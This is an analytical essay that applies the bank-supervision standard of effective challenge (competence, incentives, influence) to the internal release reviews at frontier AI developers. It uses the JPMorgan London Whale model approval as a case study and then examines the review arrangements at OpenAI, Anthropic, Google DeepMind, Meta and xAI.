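# What effective challenge would require of frontier AI developers' internal safety reviewers

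## Effective challenge in banks and release review at AI developers

Effective challenge is a US bank supervision standard for the mathematical models that banks use to price loans, value trades and estimate losses. People who did not build a model must examine it critically and be able to get it changed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, set out the standard in April 2011. They said it depends on competence, incentives and influence.

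Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and they face a similar problem. Before a new model is released, employees of the company that wants to sell it assess how dangerous it is. Bank rules don't apply to these developers, but the three conditions are general enough to apply to anyone who checks a colleague's product from inside the same firm.

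### Bank models and their validators

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. This broad definition covers a formula for predicting which borrowers will default, and also a method based on expert opinion, provided that its output is a number.

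Value-at-risk, a common measure of trading risk, is a convenient example. The bank picks a confidence level, say 95 per cent, and the model estimates the loss that the bank has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding in a day. If the model is right, losses should exceed the estimate on 12 or 13 of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on 30 days, the model almost certainly understates the risk, and the bank has probably been taking bigger positions than it meant to.

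The supervisors called this kind of danger model risk and traced it to two causes. A model can be wrong because of bad data, a poor assumption or a coding mistake, or a bank can apply a sound model to something its makers didn't design it for, such as a new product or a market that has since changed.

A validator is a bank employee who independently checks a model that others built. Much of this work happens before the bank starts using the model. The validator checks whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the data resemble the bank's real portfolio, then varies the inputs to see whether a small change has a disproportionately large effect on the result. Extreme inputs help to show where the model becomes unreliable. Once the model is in use, the validator monitors it, partly by comparing it with other models and partly by tracking how often staff override its output. A high rate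 of overrides often means that the model needs rebuilding. The validator also compares forecasts with actual outcomes, as in the count of bad trading days above. Supervisors call this back-testing when the comparison covers a period not used to develop the model.

The 2011 guidance came two and a half years after the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, but the agencies gave broader reasons for it in the OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011). An earlier OCC bulletin, from 2000, had covered only validation. Over the next decade, banks applied their models to more complex products and more ambitious tasks, such as measuring risk across a whole firm, and new international capital rules pushed them further in that direction. The agencies kept validation at the core of the new guidance but also covered how banks build, use and govern their models.

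Business managers who use a bank's models every day do question them, and the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that this can be useful, but they question selectively. They seldom object to a result that favours them, and they look mostly at the parts of a model that affect their own performance figures or pay. They may also conclude that a model is safe because decisions based on it have turned out well so far. If the model fails, the whole bank bears the loss, so agreement between the model's makers and users cannot settle whether it is good enough.

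### Incentives, competence and influence

The agencies defined effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions "and produce appropriate changes". Because of the last requirement, an accurate report that leads to no changes does not meet the definition.

Incentives are the reasons a validator has to report faults. The agencies named three sources for them: separation from the model's developers, well-designed pay, and a corporate culture that supports questioning. The plainest version of the separation rule is in the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), whose number, SR 11-7, bankers usually use for the whole package. Under that rule, validators generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. The agencies suggested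 tying validators' pay and performance reviews directly to how good, critical and unbiased their validations were.

Validators in a separate unit of a bank can still approve everything without scrutiny, so separation alone doesn't make them independent. The agencies wanted independence to be judged by actions and outcomes. They allowed the people who built a model to do some of the validation work, since they may be best placed to do it, but an independent person has to review that work critically and carry out further checks.

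Competence comes from technical knowledge and modelling skill, and the agencies added familiarity with the business that will use the model. A validator who can follow every equation may still miss that traders plan to use the model for a product it does not suit. Validators will depend on the model's makers for information, but the agencies warned against treating the makers as an objective source or as the only one.

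Influence is the power to have findings acted on. Its stated sources are explicit authority, stature within the organisation, and commitment and support from higher management. Validators should have the right to challenge the model's developers and users and to escalate their findings. The person or unit they report to needs enough standing in the bank to ensure that problems are fixed in reasonable time.

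A bank can cite titles, ranks and reporting lines as signs of influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC also offered a harder test, saying that influence may show in "a pattern of actual instances" in which the bank changed a model, or its use of a model, because of validation. This is the most useful sentence in the guidance for outsiders because it lets them look at what happened instead of formal powers. A validator may never dare to use a formal veto, or may get models changed every month without one.

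The test has weaknesses. A bank with very good models would produce few instances, and so would one with very timid validators. The change also has to result from the validation, which is hard to establish if the model's makers were going to fix the fault anyway. The agencies wrote of a pattern, so one well-publicised delay proves little. A run of serious findings followed by no change is much easier to interpret.

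### Rules for putting a model into use

A bank should validate a model before first using it, and the depth of validation should match the harm the model could do. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has dealt with them. If the deficiencies are too severe to repair within the model's design, the bank should reject the model.

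When a bank cannot do the necessary checks in advance, for instance because a new product has no history to test against, it should record this, tell users and senior management, and add other controls to make up for the uncertainty.

The bank's risk-control staff, who manage the validation process, should have the authority to restrict the use of models. They may also grant exceptions to the normal review, but these should be temporary and limited by other controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and restrictions on the model in the meantime.

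In effect, a bank's approval covers one version of a model for one set of uses, and it does not last indefinitely. The bank should review every model at least once a year and validate it again after any material change. It should keep a firm-wide inventory that records each model's intended use, restrictions and policy exceptions, with a separate entry for any variant that needs its own validation. Only approved people should be able to change the code, and the bank should log every change.

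Internal audit, the department that tests whether a bank's controls work, should assess the validators' objectivity, competence and standing, and in particular whether they have the right incentives to find and report deficiencies. Auditors should check whether validations happen on time and whether limits on models are followed, and report their findings to the board or its delegate. Auditors who have done validation work should not help assess the overall system.

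The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal bank supervisor, adopted nearly the same text in 2017. Its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* did not apply to most banks with less than $1 billion in assets, unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a far shorter text, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, reports that industry feedback and recent OCC commentary had indicated that the old guidance was more prescriptive in practice than intended, especially at community banks.

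The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but shortens its definition. It is now critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about appropriate changes during a model's life. The experts need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to effect change. The requirements for competence and influence are largely unchanged, but independence has replaced incentives. As Orrick notes, the guidance no longer covers pay, reporting lines and explicit authority to challenge in detail. Incentives still appear in the governance section, where the agencies list conflicts between model development and validation groups among the things banks should manage.

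The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 text already put outcomes above reporting lines, but it also explained how banks could recognise a good outcome. The new passages on validation omit its test of actual instances.

The rule on using a model before it has been validated has also loosened. Validation still generally comes first, but the Federal Reserve now gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the relevant people and consider controls such as limits on use. In 2011 the example was a shortage of data, which prevents validation, whereas an urgent need only makes waiting for it undesirable.

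The new guidance has little force of its own. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI carries out tasks by taking actions. The exclusion therefore covers the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic, even when a bank is the customer. The agencies' reason was that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should apply their general risk management to these systems, while simpler AI models remain covered. The OCC (2026) announced in its bulletin on the revision that the agencies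 planned to request information on banks' use of AI.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI. The bulletin creates no new requirements for banks, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, but it does contain a standard for the bank employee who oversees an AI system's output. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that this person must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does, and that merely clicking a button to approve may not amount to meaningful oversight. The standard recognisably covers competence and influence, in a setting much closer to modern AI, but it does not include incentives.

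The withdrawn 2011 guidance is therefore still the better standard for judging an AI developer. It is more specific about where each condition comes from, and it includes a test that a developer can fail based on what actually happens.

### How an AI developer reviews a release

A bank model estimates a quantity, and the bank can eventually check whether the estimate was right. A frontier AI model answers questions, writes software and operates computers. Its reviewers (the employees who assess a model's risks or safeguards before its use or release) have to work out what it could do if someone misused it or when it acts on its own. Details vary between companies, but a typical review runs roughly as follows.

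Builders, the employees who train the model or turn it into a product, first adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. During training they save versions of the model, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints a few weeks apart can behave quite differently. Reviewers often have to test one checkpoint while the builders are already improving on it, so the public may not get the version that the reviewers examined most closely.

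Reviewers then run capability tests to measure what the model can do. They choose the tests largely based on the company's safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a published policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the company must add particular safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The tests include sets of expert questions, simulated computer intrusions, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help.

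Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but if the model fails, it may lack the ability or the reviewers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Testing with less time or skill therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is.

Developers test the safeguards next, or at the same time. These may include training the model to refuse certain requests, running separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and monitoring user accounts. Testers, some from outside the company, try to get around the safeguards as a determined user would.

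The reviewers compile the evidence in a report on whether the model has reached a capability threshold, whether the safeguards are adequate, and how much risk remains with them in place. A senior reviewer or an internal committee uses the report to make a recommendation. Company leaders then decide, though who has final authority varies by developer. They can approve the release, refuse it, postpone it until a fault is fixed, or approve it conditionally, with stated limits on access, features or use.

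The company usually publishes a system card with the release, which reports on the tests and safeguards. For most outsiders, this card is the main evidence that a review took place. The company writes it, and by the time anyone else can read it, the company has already made the release decision and the model is generally in use.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff, often starts well before public release. Employees use the new model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Banks use most of their models internally, so "first use" in the 2011 guidance means first use by the bank's own staff. By that standard, a developer that finishes its review the day before public release, after weeks of internal deployment, has reviewed the model late.

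### Three questions to ask of a review

The conditions of 2011 translate into three plain questions about any release review.

1. Competence: could the reviewers have found what was wrong with the model? Skill is the core of this, but skilled people also need enough time, and access to the version that the company will actually release.
2. Incentives: did the reviewers have good reason to report what they found? Pay, shares, career prospects and the treatment of earlier critics all bear on the answer.
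3. Influence: when the reviewers reported a problem, did the company change the model, its safeguards, or the timing or terms of its release?

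## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model, a bank review under pressure

In January 2012, nine months after US supervisors published their standard for effective challenge, JPMorgan Chase replaced the value-at-risk model in its Chief Investment Office. The bank had a separate unit, the Model Review Group, to check models before use. The group approved the new model, which roughly halved the measured risk of a portfolio that later lost about $6 billion.

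Two investigations examined the approval. A task force of JPMorgan managers published a report on their own employer in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the task force's report, warned that regulators and others might see the facts differently. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force called its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, consistent with the conclusions he had reached himself. Its account of senior management therefore deserves some suspicion. Its account of the model review is more credible because it embarrasses the bank, and the Senate investigators drew on it and added internal emails.

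### A breached limit and a new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It managed $350 billion, almost double the bank's equity (Metrick, 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D*). Its Synthetic Credit Portfolio consisted of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Bruno Iksil, a trader in London, built positions so large that others in the market nicknamed him the London Whale.

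JPMorgan calculated daily value-at-risk at the 95 per cent confidence level and set a limit on it. A high reading put pressure on traders to cut their positions, and a low one gave them room to add more.

*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) recounts that the office exceeded its limit for four days in a row in January 2012. The office was already developing a new model, partly because of international capital rules. The task force found that the model's developer and the trader he reported to both thought the existing model overstated the risk.

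The bank temporarily raised the limit while the reviewers were still assessing the new model. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, shows that the bank did this in anticipation of the new model, so it was counting on an approval that its reviewers had not yet given. According to the Senate report, Dimon approved an increase in the firm-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million until the end of January.

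The office switched to the new model on 30 January, and its value-at-risk appeared to halve at once, from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report. The drop came from the new model, not from a smaller portfolio. Over the first quarter, the traders roughly tripled the portfolio's face value, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

### How the review went

One man in London built the model. He had never built a value-at-risk model before and did not get the support he had asked for, according to task force findings reported in the trade magazine CFO. He worked for the traders whose risk the model would measure, and he also ran the model once it was in use.

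On 23 January the trader he reported to emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, found some evidence that the Model Review Group sped up its work as a result. It concluded that, in doing so, the group may have been more willing to overlook the operational flaws it could see.

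The task force criticised the quality of the review more bluntly. It found that the reviewers had concentrated on the model's methodology and on test results that the investment office had supplied. They asked for only limited back-testing and did not analyse it enough. They also never compared the new model's output with the old model's for the same portfolio, because they expected the more sophisticated model to be more accurate.

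This reasoning is circular because it assumes the new model was more accurate, which is what the group had to find out. A sudden halving of measured risk would have been a good reason to look harder. The comparison would also have been easy, since the old model was still running.

The group did notice one serious weakness, which was that staff had to complete a series of Excel spreadsheets by hand, copying and pasting data from one to the next. The reviewers called this "error prone" and attached an action plan to their approval that required the office to automate the calculation when it introduced the model. The task force found that the group had no basis for thinking the office could do this in time. Neither the group nor the office's own risk managers checked afterwards whether the calculation had been automated, and it never was.

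A second issue was still unresolved when the office began using the model. In late January the reviewers learned that one pricing step ran on software the model's creator had written himself, not on the approved vendor product they had thought the office was using. They had never reviewed his software, but they let the office use it after limited checks.

The 2011 guidance called for very tight constraints in a case like this. For example, the reviewers could have kept the old model running alongside the new one and held the traders to the higher of the two risk figures until the spreadsheets were gone. Instead, the action plan listed work to be done and let the traders rely on the new model's figure in the meantime.

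### Dividing by the sum instead of the average

A formula error in the spreadsheets lowered the value-at-risk, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported from the task force's findings. To estimate how much the portfolio could lose in a day, the model used daily changes in certain market rates, including the hazard rate, which is roughly the market's estimate of the chance that a company will soon default. The model's maker meant to divide each day's change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The anonymous website Forensic Legibility describes this mistake as effectively halving the volatility input.

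With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. Yesterday's rate was 95 and today's is 105, so the change is 10.
2. The average of the two rates is 100. Dividing 10 by 100 gives a move of 10 per cent, which is the intended answer.
3. The sum of the two rates is 200. Dividing 10 by 200 gives 5 per cent, which is what the spreadsheet produced.
4. Suppose that the portfolio loses $1 million for every percentage point, and that only 5 days in 100 bring a bigger move than this one. The value-at-risk should be $10 million, but the spreadsheet puts it at $5 million.

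Dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of their average halves the measured size of every move, because the sum is always twice the average. More data would not have corrected this error.

Back-testing can catch this kind of error. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the value-at-risk is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about 20 per cent of days instead of 5 per cent, or around 50 days in a trading year instead of 12 or 13.

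The task force wrote that the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value-at-risk, but could not say by how much. It did not know whether the error affected every instrument in the portfolio, and changes in correlation would have offset part of the effect. The error may therefore not explain the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million, even though both involve a factor of two. The new model might well have produced a lower figure even with the right formula.

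The task force also could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. If it was there before 30 January, a proper back-test might have exposed it. If someone introduced it later, no test before approval could have found it, and the failure was letting staff keep changing formulas by hand after the model had passed review. The task force did find that such changes were frequent and poorly controlled.

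### The model's part in the loss

JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May 2012. It also went back from the new model to the old one and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses kept growing as the bank tried to reduce its positions, and the Senate report puts the total at at least $6.2 billion.

The loss came from the trades themselves, and neither investigation claimed that the model caused it. The task force mainly blamed the office's poor judgement and execution, and the way the traders carried out an order to reduce risk-weighted assets (RWA), the measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The trade press also reported the link to RWA in *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*. The task force listed the model's inadequate approval and implementation last among its five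 main observations.

The model ended the breach of the limit just as the traders were about to expand the portfolio. How much difference this made is uncertain, because the breach was far from the only warning. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, across five measures, and the traders carried on regardless. The SEC, the US securities regulator, also found that losses in the first quarter went undetected partly because the unit that checked the traders' valuations was ineffective.

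The two reports differ most on motive. The task force described errors, weak controls and some pressure, while the Senate report concluded that the office had "manipulated models". The emails show that people in the office wanted a lower number and expected the new model to provide it, but this does not mean that anyone planted the formula error. The law professor James Kwak argued, in comments summarised by Business Insider, that a mistake favouring the traders can survive without any plot, because the bank will act when a spreadsheet shows too much risk but can easily miss an error that shows too little.

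### Competence, incentives and influence in the Model Review Group

The group's record on competence is mixed. Its reviewers knew enough to identify manual spreadsheets as a likely source of errors, and the error turned out to be there. But they did not compare two models on the same portfolio, which would have required no rare skill. Lack of time explains this omission better than lack of knowledge, though their faith in a more sophisticated method must also have played a part.

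They also had little expert help from the business side. The investment office's own risk managers might have known how the traders would use the model, but the task force found that they played a passive part in its development and approval. CFO reported that the office's chief risk officer was new in early 2012 and still learning the job while the traders were building the positions that lost the money.

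The review group's incentives looked better on paper. The group was separate from the investment office, had not made the model and would not trade on the results. JPMorgan Chase called the group "independent" in its slides for investors. But the reviewers depended on the office for test results, and the people who supplied those results wanted a quick approval. Nobody with a comparable interest was pressing the reviewers to be slow and thorough. Some of the office's own risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices.

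The arrangement looks weakest on influence. The office needed the group's approval, which the group could in principle have withheld. By late January, though, the temporary limit was about to expire, and refusing the new model would probably have forced the traders to shrink the portfolio or ask for another increase in the limit. The reviewers demanded automation in writing but did not make it a condition of using the model, and the office ignored the demand without consequence.

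This approval would not count as an actual instance of influence under the 2011 guidance, because the group's findings changed neither the model nor its use. The losses later prompted the bank to re-examine the model, which it withdrew in May.

The remedies JPMorgan's board adopted fit this diagnosis fairly well. JPMorgan Chase announced that directors would tell management what "capabilities, stature, and independence" they expected of risk staff, a list very close to the supervisors' own conditions. Directors would also receive more systematic reports on model approvals, and a board committee would have to agree before the bank hired or dismissed its chief risk officer. The bank recovered pay from the people most directly involved in the losses, and the board halved Dimon's pay for the year to $11.5 million.

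A formal validation unit can examine a model and correctly identify a weakness in it, and still fail to challenge it effectively. An outsider who asked only whether JPMorgan had independent reviewers would have been reassured. Asking what happened to the problems those reviewers recorded would have been more useful, and the same question applies to an AI developer's safety committee.

One case cannot show how often this happens in banks, especially since Senate committees hold hearings on enormous losses and not on bad models that reviewers stopped. The Chief Investment Office may not even be typical of JPMorgan, because senior managers gave it less scrutiny than the businesses that dealt with clients, as Metrick notes. The guidance was also less than a year old, so the case is weak evidence about how banks behaved once they had absorbed it. A later section uses data on many banks to examine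 whether stronger risk controls generally go with smaller losses.

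## Who can stop a release at OpenAI and other developers

JPMorgan's reviewers could in principle have refused to approve the new risk model. OpenAI's reviewers can only advise against a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. OpenAI's board can reverse it, but only if the board learns of the problem in time.

### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

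OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), sets out the chain of decisions. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as internal agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones.

OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a new route to such harm that has no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

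A release then goes through roughly these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and submit a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is too thin, it can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.
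3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and suggests stronger ones or different terms of release.
5. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk.

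In the framework's earlier beta version, OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, whose leadership has since changed more than once.

The SAG has some powers of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. These powers are useful because they determine which questions the testers ask, but they do not extend to the release decision.

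OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the SAG. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot hold up a launch by withholding its opinion. Preventing this is reasonable, but the clause is broader than it needs to be because it sets no deadline that the SAG must first miss and doesn't require leadership to explain why it went ahead. Urgent risks do not explain the clause, since OpenAI has a separate fast-track review for them. Under the 2011 bank guidance, an exception to normal review was supposed to be temporary and come with other controls.

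Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed and whose post is expected to rotate. OpenAI says it wants to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. But a member who opposes a launch may later need to be reappointed by the executive who wanted it. OpenAI described the members as internal safety leaders when it announced the framework, but its rules do not exclude people who also build or sell models.

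The SAG must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm". This can sensibly be read as telling the SAG to recommend removing a feature, not cancelling the model, if that feature alone causes the danger. But weighing disruption against risk is the chief executive's job in this arrangement. If the reviewers soften their advice to limit disruption, the chief executive never sees what they would have recommended on safety grounds alone.

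OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Staff could therefore notice if leadership rejected the SAG's advice, but outsiders probably could not, because OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. It promises only to publish its own reasoning for major release decisions, with redactions where necessary. It also doesn't require leadership to record why it rejected a recommendation.

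Leadership also has the final say on changes to the Preparedness Framework, after hearing from the SAG. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The board committee's power to delay

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above this chain. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, so he would have helped to oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, when the SSC became an independent board committee with Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired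 general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The wording does not make clear whether the committee can do this alone, and the Preparedness Framework does not settle the question. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision.

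Kolter described the power more modestly in an interview with Fortune (2025), saying that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He may have been speaking loosely. But a chief executive can turn down a request, and at a company that releases models every few weeks, the difference between requesting a delay and ordering one would matter. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot apply the bank supervisors' test of influence, which requires a pattern of actual instances. OpenAI's release decisions in 2026, which a later section examines, provide somewhat more evidence.

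Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes and sells the models. Fortune reported that Kolter would not join the company's board but would have full rights to observe its meetings and see the information it received about AI safety decisions. These terms are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had.

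Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI's non-profit foundation and the company, but according to the foundation, he is a full member of its board and only a non-voting observer on the company's.

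Christiano makes the committee more competent. Kolter had been the only machine-learning researcher on the independent committee that OpenAI announced in September 2024, and few people have worked on alignment for as long as Christiano has. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. According to a footnote to the announcement of his appointment, he is recusing himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government loses some of the expertise that OpenAI gains.

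Company leadership still briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases after his appointment, although OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams. If leadership has rejected a SAG recommendation, the committee may hear about it mainly from the people who rejected it. The bank guidance warned validators against a similar reliance on a model's makers.

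### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic gives one of its reviewers more formal power. Its Responsible Scaling Policy creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees compliance with the policy and shares release decisions with the chief executive. If both must agree, the officer can effectively veto a release, but Anthropic has not specified what happens when they disagree. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, provide oversight. The trust's main power is to choose a majority of the directors.

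Until 2026 the policy also committed Anthropic, regardless of who held which title, to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded the safeguards the company could put in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

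There is a serious argument for the change. If one developer stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models may end up with companies that take fewer precautions, and the pause may not make anyone safer. A company that promises to stop regardless of what others do might also break that promise under pressure, which might do more damage than honestly making a weaker promise.

The change still reduces the reviewers' influence. Under the old rule, a finding that safeguards were inadequate was enough to require a pause, and an executive who wanted to continue had to dispute the finding or break a public commitment. Now an executive can accept the finding and argue that a competitor is too close behind for the company to pause. Executives have insight into competitors' progress that reviewers who study biological weapons or computer intrusions lack, and they also have a stronger commercial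 reason to conclude that the race is close.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. An outsider can check these conditions more easily than a judgement about which developer is ahead. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On paper, OpenAI kept a stopping rule like the one Anthropic gave up, but OpenAI's leadership, which would have to follow the rule, can also amend it.

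### Rules at five developers

Other companies disclose less about who decides on releases. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) leaves approval to corporate governance bodies, and an earlier version from the same year named the company's AGI Safety Council as an example. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI plans to make named employees responsible for particular risks, but does not describe a chain of approval for releases.

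| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Record of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Board; the SSC can review decisions | SAG's reasoning on file; no duty to publish its advice or leadership's reasons for rejecting it |
| Anthropic | Internal safety teams, through written risk assessments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, under its general powers | No specific public rule |
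| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Corporate governance bodies | No public rule | No public rule |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Leadership team | No public rule | No public rule |
| xAI | No public rule; named employees own particular risks | No public rule | No public rule | No public rule |

This section covers only published rules. A company with a vague policy may have a strict internal process, and any company's board can in principle overrule its managers. OpenAI looks bad in much of this section partly because it has published enough detail to criticise, whereas readers can't check for something like a "filibuster" clause in a policy that does not identify the decision-maker.

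None of the five companies commits to telling the public when its leadership releases a model against its reviewers' advice. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company's leaders always follow that advice or often ignore it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI has had one review body that it did not fully control. In a document for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes the two companies established in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. Staff documented the risks, tests and safeguards in detail. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

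Microsoft said that the companies had used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But in 2022 Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's approval.

The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarising a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

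According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time, yet someone at OpenAI advised against the plan and so must have known of it. Most likely, some staff knew and the directors did not. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but after The New Yorker published its investigation, the company confirmed that they had.

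Microsoft's 2023 claim could still be true, since the joint board may have reviewed GPT-4 later, before its public release. By the standard of the bank guidance, that review would have come too late for the users in India. It is also unclear how much of GPT-4 the joint board had approved. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to the model. Helen Toner, another director at the time, asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one. Toner later voted to dismiss Altman, so she is not a neutral witness. But such approvals leave documents, which should make the dispute easy to settle.

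A third episode emerged in 2026, when Musk, who had helped to found and fund OpenAI, went to court over its shift from non-profit to commercial company. On 6 May the court heard a video deposition from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

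Murati's testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation because she risked prosecution for perjury. She was also senior enough to know how OpenAI reviewed its models. But she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and had been in conflict with Altman, who she said had undermined her. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict does little to confirm or refute her testimony, because those claims were about OpenAI's turn to profit and the court did not have to decide whether Altman had misled her about a safety review.

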